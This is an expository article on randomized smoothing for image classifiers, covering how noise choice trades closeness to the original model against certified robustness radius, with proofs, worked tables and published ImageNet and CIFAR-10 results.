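# Can a smoothed classifier stay close to the original model and still be certified?

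## What is averaged, what is certified, and how closeness is measured

Randomized smoothing is a method for building a classifier whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs an existing model on each copy and averages the results. The proof is possible because the average changes slowly as the input changes. But the averaged model's answers can differ from the original model's. The choice of noise controls both how much they differ and how large an input change the proof covers.

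Adversarial perturbations are small changes that an attacker picks to make a classifier give a different answer. In the best-known example, reproduced in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that rested only on experiments, so researchers turned to certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change up to a stated size alters the prediction.

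Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an image. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes one pixel by 3 and another by 4. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel, 4. If the attacker instead changes all four pixels by 2, the norms are 8, 4 and 2, so the second attack is larger than the first in L1 but smaller in the other two. An L1, L2 or L-infinity attack is a change that stays within a limit on that norm. For real photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 change of 1.0 (with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1) could change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

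### The original model and its average

The base classifier f is the original model, before any averaging. With two classes, f(x) is a soft score, a number between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to the first class at input x. The model predicts that class when the score exceeds one half. Some base classifiers output only a label, which is equivalent to a score of exactly 0 or 1.

Now let z be random noise from some perturbation distribution D (many papers call it the smoothing distribution). The smoothed score is the mean of the base classifier's score over that noise:

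g(x) = E[f(x + z)]

The smoothed model predicts the first class when g(x) is above one half. With more than two classes, it averages the score of each class and predicts the class with the highest average. The noise level, sigma, is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. For an image, it measures how much the noise typically changes each pixel. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula whether the base classifier outputs probabilities or only labels. The formula averages the probabilities if there are any, and otherwise gives the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to each class.

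Certificate formulas use the exact value of this mean, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so in practice it is estimated from samples. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, allot 2,000 runs of the model per photograph for standard smoothing, 50 to pick the label and 1,950 to bound its score. With 1,950 samples, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error) gives 95 percent confidence that the true mean is at most 0.028 below the sample mean. A careful user subtracts 0.028 from the sample mean before claiming a certificate, and accepts a small chance that the claim is wrong.

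The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. Direct proofs about f exist, but they usually need access to the network's internals, and Anderson and colleagues point out that the general problem is NP-hard for neural networks. Smoothing avoids this problem by replacing f with g. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's prediction is constant in a ball around the input, which may not be true of f. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy g. If the system's owner chose f, tested it and trusts its scores, that trust applies to g only to the extent that g stays close to f.

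Three quantities make this precise.

- The score deviation is |g(x) − f(x)|, the distance between the smoothed score and the original score at the same input.
- The margin is the amount by which the smoothed score of the predicted class exceeds one half.
- The score shift is the most that the smoothed score can fall, for any base classifier whatever, when an attacker moves the input by a permitted amount.

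If the margin is larger than the score shift, no permitted attack can lower the smoothed score to one half, so the prediction does not change. The certified radius at x is the attack size up to which this argument holds. The deviation and the margin depend on the model, the input and the noise, whereas the shift depends only on the noise and which attacks are permitted.

### The total variation certificate

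Suppose the attacker moves the input from x to x + v. The smoothed score at the new point averages f over x + v + z, which is the same as leaving x where it was and moving the noise by v. If the noise has density p, then

g(x) − g(x + v) = ∫ f(x + z) [p(z) − p(z − v)] dz

We assume only that f lies between 0 and 1. The integral is therefore largest when f is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere, which makes it equal to the integral of the bracket's positive part. This is the total variation distance between the noise and its displaced copy, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. For an attack of size up to r, the score shift is the largest total variation distance over all displacements v of norm at most r.

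Suppose the base classifier gives x a score of 1. Then g(x) equals 1 minus the deviation, the margin is one half minus the deviation, and the prediction has a certificate whenever

deviation + shift < 1/2

For this argument to work, the deviation and the shift must therefore sum to less than one half. The limit is lower when the base classifier is less confident; if f(x) is 0.8, the sum must stay below 0.3.

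*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves the version for many classes. The smoothed prediction stays the same under a displacement if the gap between the top score and the runner-up is more than twice the total variation distance. With two classes, the gap is twice the margin, which gives the condition above. The paper also proves that any gap threshold that guarantees stability for every base classifier must be at least the total variation distance. When the distance is 0.2, for example, the proof constructs a base classifier with a smoothed score of 0.6 at the original input and exactly 0.5 at the displaced one. A rule that works for all models and uses only the gap can therefore improve on the total variation certificate by at most a factor of two.

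The first certificate for smoothing came from work on data privacy. Differential privacy is a standard for randomized computations on a database. It requires that when one record changes, the probability of any outcome grow by at most a factor e^ε plus a small allowance δ. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the noise makes the scores private in this sense for every change of a permitted size, then the average scores cannot move much either, and the prediction is safe when

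top score > e^(2ε) × runner-up score + (1 + e^ε) δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values used in their experiments, a two-class prediction needs a smoothed score above roughly 0.90. With ε = 0, the privacy requirement becomes a bound of δ on the total variation distance, and the condition becomes a gap of more than 2δ between the top two smoothed scores, which is the lemma of Blum and colleagues. The allowance δ adds no chance of failure to the certificate, because scores never exceed 1 and a privacy failure of probability δ can therefore move an average score by at most δ. Cohen and colleagues later showed that this guarantee was loose for Gaussian noise and replaced it with the largest radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

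### Where the conflict comes from

Suppose a base classifier f outputs only 0 or 1, and f(x) = 1. The smoothed score at x is the probability that a noisy copy of x keeps the label, so the deviation is the probability that noise flips it. If that probability is below one half, the margin is one half minus the deviation.

For one fixed distribution, then, the two aims do not conflict at all. A smoothed score closer to the original means a larger margin, and since the noise fixes the shift, a larger margin can only help the certified radius. When noise flips the label more than half the time, the smoothed model predicts the other class, and it may do so with a comfortable margin and a certificate for a label that the original model did not give. (Soft scores loosen the link. If smoothing lifts a score from 0.6 to 0.9, the deviation is 0.3 and yet the margin is larger than it would have been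 with no deviation.)

The choice of noise distribution puts closeness and certification in conflict. With no noise, the deviation is zero, but the distribution is a single point that never overlaps with its displaced copy, so the shift is 1 and the certificate is useless. Very wide noise overlaps almost completely with its displaced copy, but it makes the smoothed score nearly the same everywhere, whatever the original model predicted at x.

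A one-dimensional example shows both regimes. Let f be 1 for inputs between −50 and 50 and 0 elsewhere, and let the input be 0 and the noise be uniform between −a and a. For v up to 2a, the total variation distance between this noise and the same noise shifted by v is v/(2a).

| Half-width a of the noise | Smoothed score at 0 | Score deviation | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
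| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 80 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

Up to a half-width of 50, wider noise increases the certified radius without changing the score, because every noisy copy still lands in the region where f is 1. Past 50, the radius falls because the deviation reduces the margin faster than the wider noise reduces the shift. Half-widths of 20 and 80 give the same certified radius at very different distances from the original score, so the radius alone does not show how faithful the smoothed model is. The certificate is also conservative. In the first three rows, the smoothed prediction survives every change smaller than 50, but the total variation argument proves this only in the second.

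Real image classifiers seem to lose considerable accuracy when smoothed at the noise levels people use. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes the noise level as controlling a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. The results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fit that description. Their smoothed model classified 67 percent of unperturbed images correctly at a noise level of 0.25 and 44 percent at 1.0, while the radius for which each level was the best choice rose from 0.5 to 3.0.

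### Agreement with the model and agreement with the truth

Those percentages compare predictions with the true labels, so they don't measure closeness to the original model. The weak form of closeness is label agreement, which means only that f and g predict the same class at x. The strong form is score agreement, which means that their scores are nearly equal, as measured by the score deviation. If smoothing lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60, the label stays the same even though the score changes a lot. A small change from 0.52 to 0.48 switches the label, and this improves accuracy if the true class is the one with the lower original score.

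Accuracy is thus a poor measure of closeness. In a two-class problem, two models that are each right on 60 percent of inputs can disagree on up to 80 percent of them if they make their mistakes on different inputs. However, if two models disagree on only 5 percent of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 points.

Most published results are nevertheless accuracies, of two kinds. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate at a stated radius. On ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues started from a network with a clean accuracy of 77.5 percent. Their protected versions, built to withstand L2 attacks of size 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, had clean accuracies of 68.3, 57.7 and 37.7 percent. The version built for 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59 percent against attacks smaller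 than 0.09. The drops in clean accuracy cannot be attributed to averaging alone, because the researchers put a noisy autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) in front of the original model and then trained the model further.

A certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. In the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, with Gaussian noise at a level of 0.5 and an L2 radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70.06 percent of the images, but its certified accuracy was 56.08 percent, so about 14 percent of the images had a provably stable wrong answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an extreme example, a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class an average score of 0.75 everywhere. Every input gets a certificate, but the accuracy is low. If that constant 0.75 is the base classifier's own score, smoothing changes nothing,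 so the score deviation is also zero at every input.

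## Gaussian noise

The usual choice of noise against L2 attacks is Gaussian: each coordinate of the input gets an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(1) = 0.841 is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If there are two classes and the predicted class has a smoothed score of p, the certified radius is

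R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A smoothed score of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ, and a score of 0.99 gives 2.33σ. Cohen and colleagues proved this formula and also proved that nobody can improve it using p alone. For any displacement longer than R, some base classifier has the same smoothed score at x and a different smoothed prediction at the displaced point. (With more classes, the radius is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top score and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.)

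### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

For a fixed displacement v of length r, the proof requires finding the base classifier with the lowest smoothed score at x + v among all those with a smoothed score of p at x. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the same problem for statistical tests in 1933. They showed that the best way to tell two distributions apart, at a fixed rate of false alarms, is to compare the ratio of their densities with a threshold.

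Here the two distributions are the noisy copies of x, with density q₀, and the noisy copies of x + v, with density q₁. At a point t their ratio is

q₁(t) / q₀(t) = exp( v·(t − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) )

This depends only on how far t lies from x along v, and it grows with that distance. The candidate for the worst classifier, f*, therefore outputs 1 on the near side of a plane perpendicular to v and 0 beyond it. The noise along v is normal with standard deviation σ, so f* has a smoothed score of p at x when the plane lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

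To see that no classifier does worse, let k be the density ratio on the plane, and let f be any other base classifier with scores between 0 and 1 and the same smoothed score p at x. Because f and f* have equal averages under q₀, subtracting k times q₀ changes nothing, and the difference between their smoothed scores at x + v is

∫ (f − f*) (q₁ − k q₀) dt

On the near side, f* is 1 and the ratio is at most k, so both factors are zero or negative. On the far side, both factors are zero or positive. The product is therefore never negative, and the smoothed score of f at x + v is at least that of f*.

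The point x + v is closer to the plane than x is by r, so the smoothed score of f* there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This score stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. The formula is the best possible because the smoothed prediction of f* changes just beyond this radius.

The same argument holds when f outputs soft scores instead of labels. Moving the input by r lowers Φ⁻¹(g) by at most r/σ, and exchanging the roles of x and x + v gives the same limit on how much the move can raise it. The function Φ⁻¹(g(x)) therefore changes by at most 1/σ times the distance moved, which makes it 1/σ-Lipschitz. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same result by bounding the slope of the smoothed score. The steepest possible slope is 0.40/σ where the score is 0.5, but only 0.18/σ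 where it is 0.9 and 0.027/σ where it is 0.99, so a high smoothed score falls slowly at first.

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, and Cohen and colleagues show what that means for image resolution. Take a smoothed classifier for small images, and build one for images with twice the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels before running the original network. Averaging four pixels halves the noise, so the new classifier can use twice the noise level and still have the same smoothed scores, and its certified radius doubles. (The gain is smaller than it sounds. An attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount also has twice the L2 size on the larger image.)

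### How much the total variation certificate gives away

The previous section's certificate, which compares the margin with the total variation distance, also works for Gaussian noise. The distance between the noise and a copy displaced by r is 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1. Suppose the base classifier gives x a score of 1. The two certificates then give these radii:

| Score deviation | Smoothed score | Total variation radius | Exact radius |
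|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.05σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.32σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.35σ | 3.09σ |

The certificates differ because the total variation distance is the largest fall in smoothed score over all base classifiers, whatever their score at x. For a displacement of 1.05σ, the largest fall is 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3, and it occurs for a classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two points. A classifier that starts at 0.9 can fall only to 0.59 over the same distance, which is still above 0.5, so its prediction doesn't change.

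The rule that deviation and shift must sum to less than one half is still valid for Gaussian noise, but it is too strict when the deviation is small. Under the total variation certificate, the radius cannot exceed 1.35σ, however small the deviation. Under the exact certificate, reducing the deviation from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the radius by 0.76σ. This is consistent with the result of Blum and colleagues that a rule based on the gap between scores can beat total variation by at most a factor of two. That factor limits how much the required gap can shrink at a given radius. When the score is near 1, even a slightly smaller required gap can allow a much larger radius.

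### A flat boundary, where noise gains nothing

Let the base classifier be a half-space, with label 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, and let x lie at distance m from the plane on the first side. The smoothed score is Φ(m/σ), so the certified radius is σ × m/σ = m, whatever the noise level. For m = 1:

| Noise level σ | Score deviation | Exact radius | Total variation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
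| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.97 |

The original classifier was already robust up to distance m, the distance to its boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a half-space classifier changes no labels and that the formula gives exactly the distance to the boundary. More noise moves the score further from the original without adding robustness. The values in the last column grow only because the total variation bound gets tighter.

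### A thin wrong region, where noise gains a lot

Now suppose the base classifier outputs 1 everywhere except in a thin slab, where it outputs 0. The slab lies between distances 0.10 and 0.12 from x in some direction and extends without limit sideways. People often picture adversarial examples this way, as small pockets of wrong answers close to ordinary inputs.

| Noise level σ | Score deviation at x | Certified radius at x | Smoothed score in the middle of the slab |
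|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 10⁻²² | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.0146 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.0156 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 2.41 | 0.99 |

The deviation at x is about 1.5 percent at both σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, but the certified radius is ten times larger at σ = 0.5. Past σ = 0.11 there is no trade-off, because more noise both increases the radius and brings the score at x closer to the original. The score moves closer because the slab is so thin that very wide noise mostly misses it.

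The last column shows that the extra robustness comes from changing the original model's label in the slab. In the middle of the slab, the original score is 0. At σ = 0.01, the smoothed score there is 0.32, so the smoothed model keeps the slab's original label and the certificate at x stops at the slab's edge. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed score there is 0.98, a score deviation of 98 percent, and the smoothed model no longer gives the slab its original label.

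For any base classifier f and any valid certificate for its smoothed version g, suppose f and g agree at x, and the certified radius is larger than the distance from x to the nearest point where f changes its label. Then the certified ball contains a point where f gives the other label and g does not. Smoothing therefore adds robustness only where it changes the original model's labels, and a small deviation at x does not rule out a large one nearby. Removing the slab where f gives the other label is an improvement if the slab is an accident of training, but an error if it is a narrow but real category. The certificate is the same in both cases.

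Smoothing can also change the model's prediction at x itself. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional case in which the original model gives one label inside an interval centred on x and another label outside it. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, about 54 percent of noisy copies land outside, so the smoothed model predicts the outside label at x, with a certified radius of 0.1. This radius is far too small, because the smoothed prediction never changes, however far the input moves. An interval of fixed width catches the most noise when it is centred on the input, so moving the input in either direction only increases the share of noisy copies that land outside. By choosing the width, they can make the certified radius as small as they like while the true radius stays infinite.

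### What happens as the noise goes to zero

If smoothing helps only by overruling the original model, very small noise should not help, and a short calculation confirms this. Let f output only labels, and let m be the distance from x to the nearest region with the other label. Noise shorter than m cannot flip the label, so the deviation is at most the probability that the noise is longer than m. The deviation is also at least the probability that the noisy input lands in a given small ball inside the other region. If the region has some volume near its closest point to x, we can choose a ball whose distance from x is as close to m as we like.

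For small σ, both probabilities shrink like exp(−m²/(2σ²)), apart from factors that matter much less. The normal tail 1 − Φ(s) shrinks like exp(−s²/2) in the same sense. Matching the two gives Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ m/σ, so

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p) → m as σ → 0

As σ shrinks to 0, the exact certified radius approaches the base classifier's distance to its boundary, as the slab shows at σ = 0.01. The radius can also approach this distance from below. For the previous section's classifier, which outputs 1 between −50 and 50, the Gaussian radius at 0 is 42 when σ = 25 and 48.6 when σ = 10. It never reaches 50 because noise can cross either end, while the worst-case half-space has only one boundary.

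The limit holds only for a classifier that outputs labels. If f gives x and its surroundings a soft score of 0.8, the smoothed score tends to 0.8 as σ shrinks, and the radius, about 0.84σ, goes to zero. Images also require a very small σ to keep the noise small. Gaussian noise in d dimensions almost always has length close to σ√d, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so σ must be below about 0.0013 for the noise to be typically shorter than 0.5.

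### Sampling, and the cap it puts on the radius

So far p has been the exact smoothed score. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called Certify. Certify first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label as its guess. Then it draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get that label, and uses the binomial distribution to compute a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most 0.001. If the bound is above one half, Certify returns the label and σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise it abstains. The second batch has to be fresh because the label may have won the first batch partly by luck.

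Even perfect agreement among the copies leaves some doubt. A label with true probability p wins all n draws with probability pⁿ, so n wins out of n cannot exclude any p for which pⁿ is at least the permitted failure probability α. The lower bound is therefore never higher than α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 that is 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More samples raise this cap very slowly:

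| Noisy copies | Largest radius (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| about 24 million | 5σ |

The cap sets a minimum noise level for a given radius, which limits how close the smoothed classifier can stay to the original model. To certify a radius of 1 with 100,000 samples, σ must be at least 0.26, however robust the original model is. For an input at distance 1 from the boundary of a half-space classifier, the exact certificate at σ = 0.1 is 1, but the sampled certificate cannot exceed 0.38. As the noise shrinks, the sampled certificate therefore tends to zero instead of the input's distance to the original model's decision boundary.

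### The 2019 results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a standard network (ResNet-50) as the base classifier. The entries are percentages.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

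The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 0.95 in the first row and 1.9 in the second. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, attributes the sudden drop at the end of such curves to the binomial bound, which is looser than necessary when nearly all copies agree. His randomized version of the bound, which fails exactly as often as permitted, softens the drop.

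The radius is a function of the smoothed score, so the table also gives some evidence of how close the smoothed classifier stays to the original model. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires a score of Φ(2) = 0.977. So 37 percent of the photographs got the correct label in at least 97.7 percent of their noisy copies, and another 20 percent got it less reliably. At σ = 1.0, the same radius requires only 84.1 percent of the copies, but fewer photographs (33 percent) reached it. On these networks, the extra noise lowered the scores by more than it lowered the requirement. At a radius of 2.0, only the higher noise level could certify any photographs.

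These figures don't isolate the effect of averaging. Each row uses a different network, trained on images with that row's level of noise, so the fall in clean accuracy from 67 to 44 percent reflects both averaging and training. With 500 photographs, differences of three or four points could also be due to chance. Salman and colleagues soon raised the certified accuracy at 0.5 from 49 to 56 percent by training the network differently while keeping the same certificate.

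### Making certification cheaper

In the 2019 tests, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 photographs commonly used for testing would take more than 1,500 hours.

Some of this computation can be avoided without weakening the guarantee. A user who only wants to know whether a prediction is safe at radius r has to decide whether p exceeds Φ(r/σ), and a few hundred copies are often enough. However, checking an ordinary confidence bound after every sample gives it many chances to be wrong. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, so the user can stop at any time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, his method needed an average of 531 copies per image to decide a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 to decide a radius of 2, compared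 with the usual 100,000.

A 2026 method by Zargarbashi and colleagues goes further by changing what the certificate guarantees. Their proxy certificates use a single noisy copy of the image instead of many, and approve a prediction if its score on that copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only images that fail it can produce false approvals, which are predictions that the proxy approves even though an attack has changed them. The researchers then choose the lowest threshold that keeps false approvals rare enough.

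In this last step, the Gaussian bound on smoothed scores also limits how much an attack of size r can raise the proxy's approval rate. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, keeping false approvals below 5 percent under attack requires calibrating to a false approval rate of about 2.7 percent without an attack. The required rate falls to 0.4 percent at r = 0.5 and 0.08 percent at r = 0.75. Calibrating to 0.08 percent requires at least 1,200 calibration images, and the researchers used between 200 and 500, so the basic method certifies nothing at r = 0.75.

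On ImageNet at r = 0.14, the proxy certified 56 percent of the photographs, compared with 70 percent for full sampling, and its certified accuracy was 48.5 percent, compared with 56.1 percent. Certification with the proxy took one run of the network, or 51 including the vote that picks the label, while full sampling took 2,000. At r = 0.5, the proxy certified only 29 percent of the photographs, compared with 55 percent for full sampling. A second mode runs full sampling whenever the proxy does not certify a photograph. At r = 0.14, this mode certified 72 percent of the photographs and used 2.4 times less computation than full sampling alone. In both modes, the 5 percent figure for false approvals is an average over future inputs, so the false approvals may be concentrated in one class, and a user with a single approved image has no guarantee about that image.

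In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the smoothed scores directly from the clean image. They compare its predictions with sampled scores on held-out images, measure how much it tends to overestimate them, and subtract that amount before computing the radius. Whenever the resulting radius is positive, the second network's label also matches the smoothed model's, up to the stated failure probability. Across four image collections, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy obtained by sampling 10,000 noisy copies. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

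However, the main comparison uses a failure probability of 25 percent, while Cohen and colleagues use 0.1 percent, so up to a quarter of inputs may have an overstated score. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out images, which is not true of inputs that an attacker has altered. This gap is more serious than the averaging in proxy certificates, whose calibration explicitly allows for attacked inputs.

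A third approach, from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), needs neither the noisy copies nor the second network. It runs the network once and approximates the network's internal features near the input with a linear function. It uses this approximation to estimate how noise would spread the output scores, then samples from the estimated distribution, which takes little computation. This reduced the computation needed for certification by a factor of nearly ten and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

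They give a theoretical argument that the certificates are valid, but their confidence bound covers only the error of sampling from the approximation, and the linear step assumes small noise. The two shapes above show why that assumption matters. A linear approximation loses nothing on the half-space, which is already linear, but it would miss the slab at distance 0.10 entirely, because the slab does not affect the slope of the function at x.

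## Uniform noise against changes of bounded total size

With brightness between 0 and 1, an L1 attack of size 1 can turn one black pixel white or change 255 pixels by one level each. Gaussian noise certifies the same radius as before, σΦ⁻¹(p), because an attack that changes only one pixel has the same size in L1 and L2. Other kinds of noise can certify a larger radius.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b) at each pixel, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Uniform noise gives each pixel an independent draw between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube of half-width λ. For a smoothed score of p, the certified L1 radii are

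Laplace: R = −b log(2(1 − p))

Uniform: R = λ(2p − 1)

The uniform radius comes from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives both radii, and the Gaussian one, from a single rule. If the pixels get independent noise from the same symmetric density, and the logarithm of that density is concave, the L1 radius is the p-quantile of the noise on one pixel. The worst base classifier depends on a single pixel and outputs 1 when that pixel is below some threshold. Its smoothed score is p when the threshold exceeds the pixel's original value by the p-quantile, and an attack that raises the pixel by that amount lowers the score to one half.

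The standard deviation σ is √2 b for Laplace noise and λ/√3 for uniform noise. At equal variance, the radii are:

| Smoothed score | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16σ | 0.25σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.9 | 1.14σ | 1.28σ | 1.39σ |
| 0.99 | 2.77σ | 2.33σ | 1.70σ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for scores up to about 0.93, Gaussian noise does so by a small margin from there to about 0.95, and Laplace noise does so above that. The uniform radius cannot exceed λ, or 1.73σ, however high the score, while the only ceiling on the Laplace radius comes from sampling.

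### The volume that an attack uncovers

An attack v shifts the cube of noisy copies by v. The worst base classifier outputs 1 on the strip that the cube leaves and 0 on the strip that it enters, so the score falls by the strip's share of the cube. That share is r/(2λ) if v changes one pixel by r, and slightly less if v changes two pixels by r/2 each, because the two strips overlap at a corner. The largest score shift is therefore r/(2λ), which gives the uniform radius above.

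This fall is the same whatever the starting score, so the total variation certificate is exact for uniform noise, although it was too strict for Gaussian noise. If the base classifier gives x a score of 1, each percentage point of score deviation reduces the radius by 0.02λ.

With uniform noise, the deviation can be exactly zero, which is impossible with Gaussian or Laplace noise unless the base classifier outputs 1 almost everywhere. But a zero deviation requires the base classifier to give the same score throughout the cube, where every pixel may change by up to λ, and the certificate then covers only a total change of λ. A typical noisy copy of a 224 by 224 colour photograph differs from the original by a total of about 75,000λ.

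The same calculation works for uniform noise on a convex set S of any shape. Let S have volume 1. A small displacement v sweeps out new volume equal to the length of v times the area of the shadow that S casts in that direction. Yang and colleagues looked for the shape that makes the largest swept volume as small as possible over all permitted attacks. In two dimensions, the largest swept area per unit of attack size is:

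| Shape with area 1 | L1 attacks | L2 attacks | L-infinity attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with sides along the axes | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Square standing on a corner | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The upright square is best against L1 attacks, the disc against L2 and the tilted square against L-infinity. The differences grow with dimension. For L1 attacks on images with thousands of pixels, the figure stays at 1 for a cube but rises to about 1.65 for an L2 ball and 2.72 for an L1 ball.

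In any number of dimensions, the best set for these three kinds of attack is the attack's Wulff crystal. It is named after the physicist George Wulff, who in 1901 described the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy at a fixed volume. The Wulff crystal consists of all sums of one point from each line segment joining opposite corners of the set of permitted attacks. The corners of the L1 ball lie on the axes, so the sums fill a cube. For L2 attacks, every point of the sphere counts as a corner, and the crystal is a ball. For L-infinity attacks on images, the crystal is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from.

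Yang and colleagues extend the result to non-uniform noise by looking at its level sets, the surfaces on which the density is constant. These are spheres for Gaussian noise and L1 balls for Laplace noise. Among symmetric densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, the score falls most slowly, at a score of one half, when the level sets are shaped like the Wulff crystal. Fixing the volumes indirectly controls the variance. The radii are consistent with this ordering. At equal variance and a score of 0.5 + ε, with ε very small, the radius is 3.46εσ for uniform noise, 2.51εσ for Gaussian noise and 1.41εσ for Laplace noise.

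However, the theorem ranks distributions only for inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, where the score is close to one half. At a score of 0.99 the order reverses, and the Laplace radius is 63 percent larger than the uniform one. This is because each unit of attack can add a fixed amount to the error, 1 − p, under uniform noise, but can only multiply it by a fixed factor under Laplace noise, so a large attack is needed to raise a very small error to one half.

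### Laplace and uniform noise on real images

To compare distributions in practice, Yang and colleagues trained separate networks on each kind of noise over the same range of variances. They certified each network as Cohen and colleagues did, with 100,000 noisy copies per image. For each radius, they reported the highest certified accuracy across all noise levels. The Laplace figures come from earlier work by Teng and colleagues. All entries are percentages.

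| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |

The formulas explain part of the gap. At a noise level of 1.0, certifying a radius of 1.0 requires a score of 0.79 with uniform noise and 0.88 with Laplace noise. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) reruns the uniform experiments on CIFAR-10 and lists the best noise level for each radius. At those levels, the required score is always between 0.75 and 0.86, a range where uniform noise gives a larger radius than Laplace noise.

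The shape of the noise seems to matter more than whether its range is bounded. Yang and colleagues also tried two families of unbounded noise with cube-shaped level sets, and both matched uniform noise. As in the Gaussian tests, the training changed along with the noise, so some of the 20-point gap at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 may come from the training rather than the certificate.

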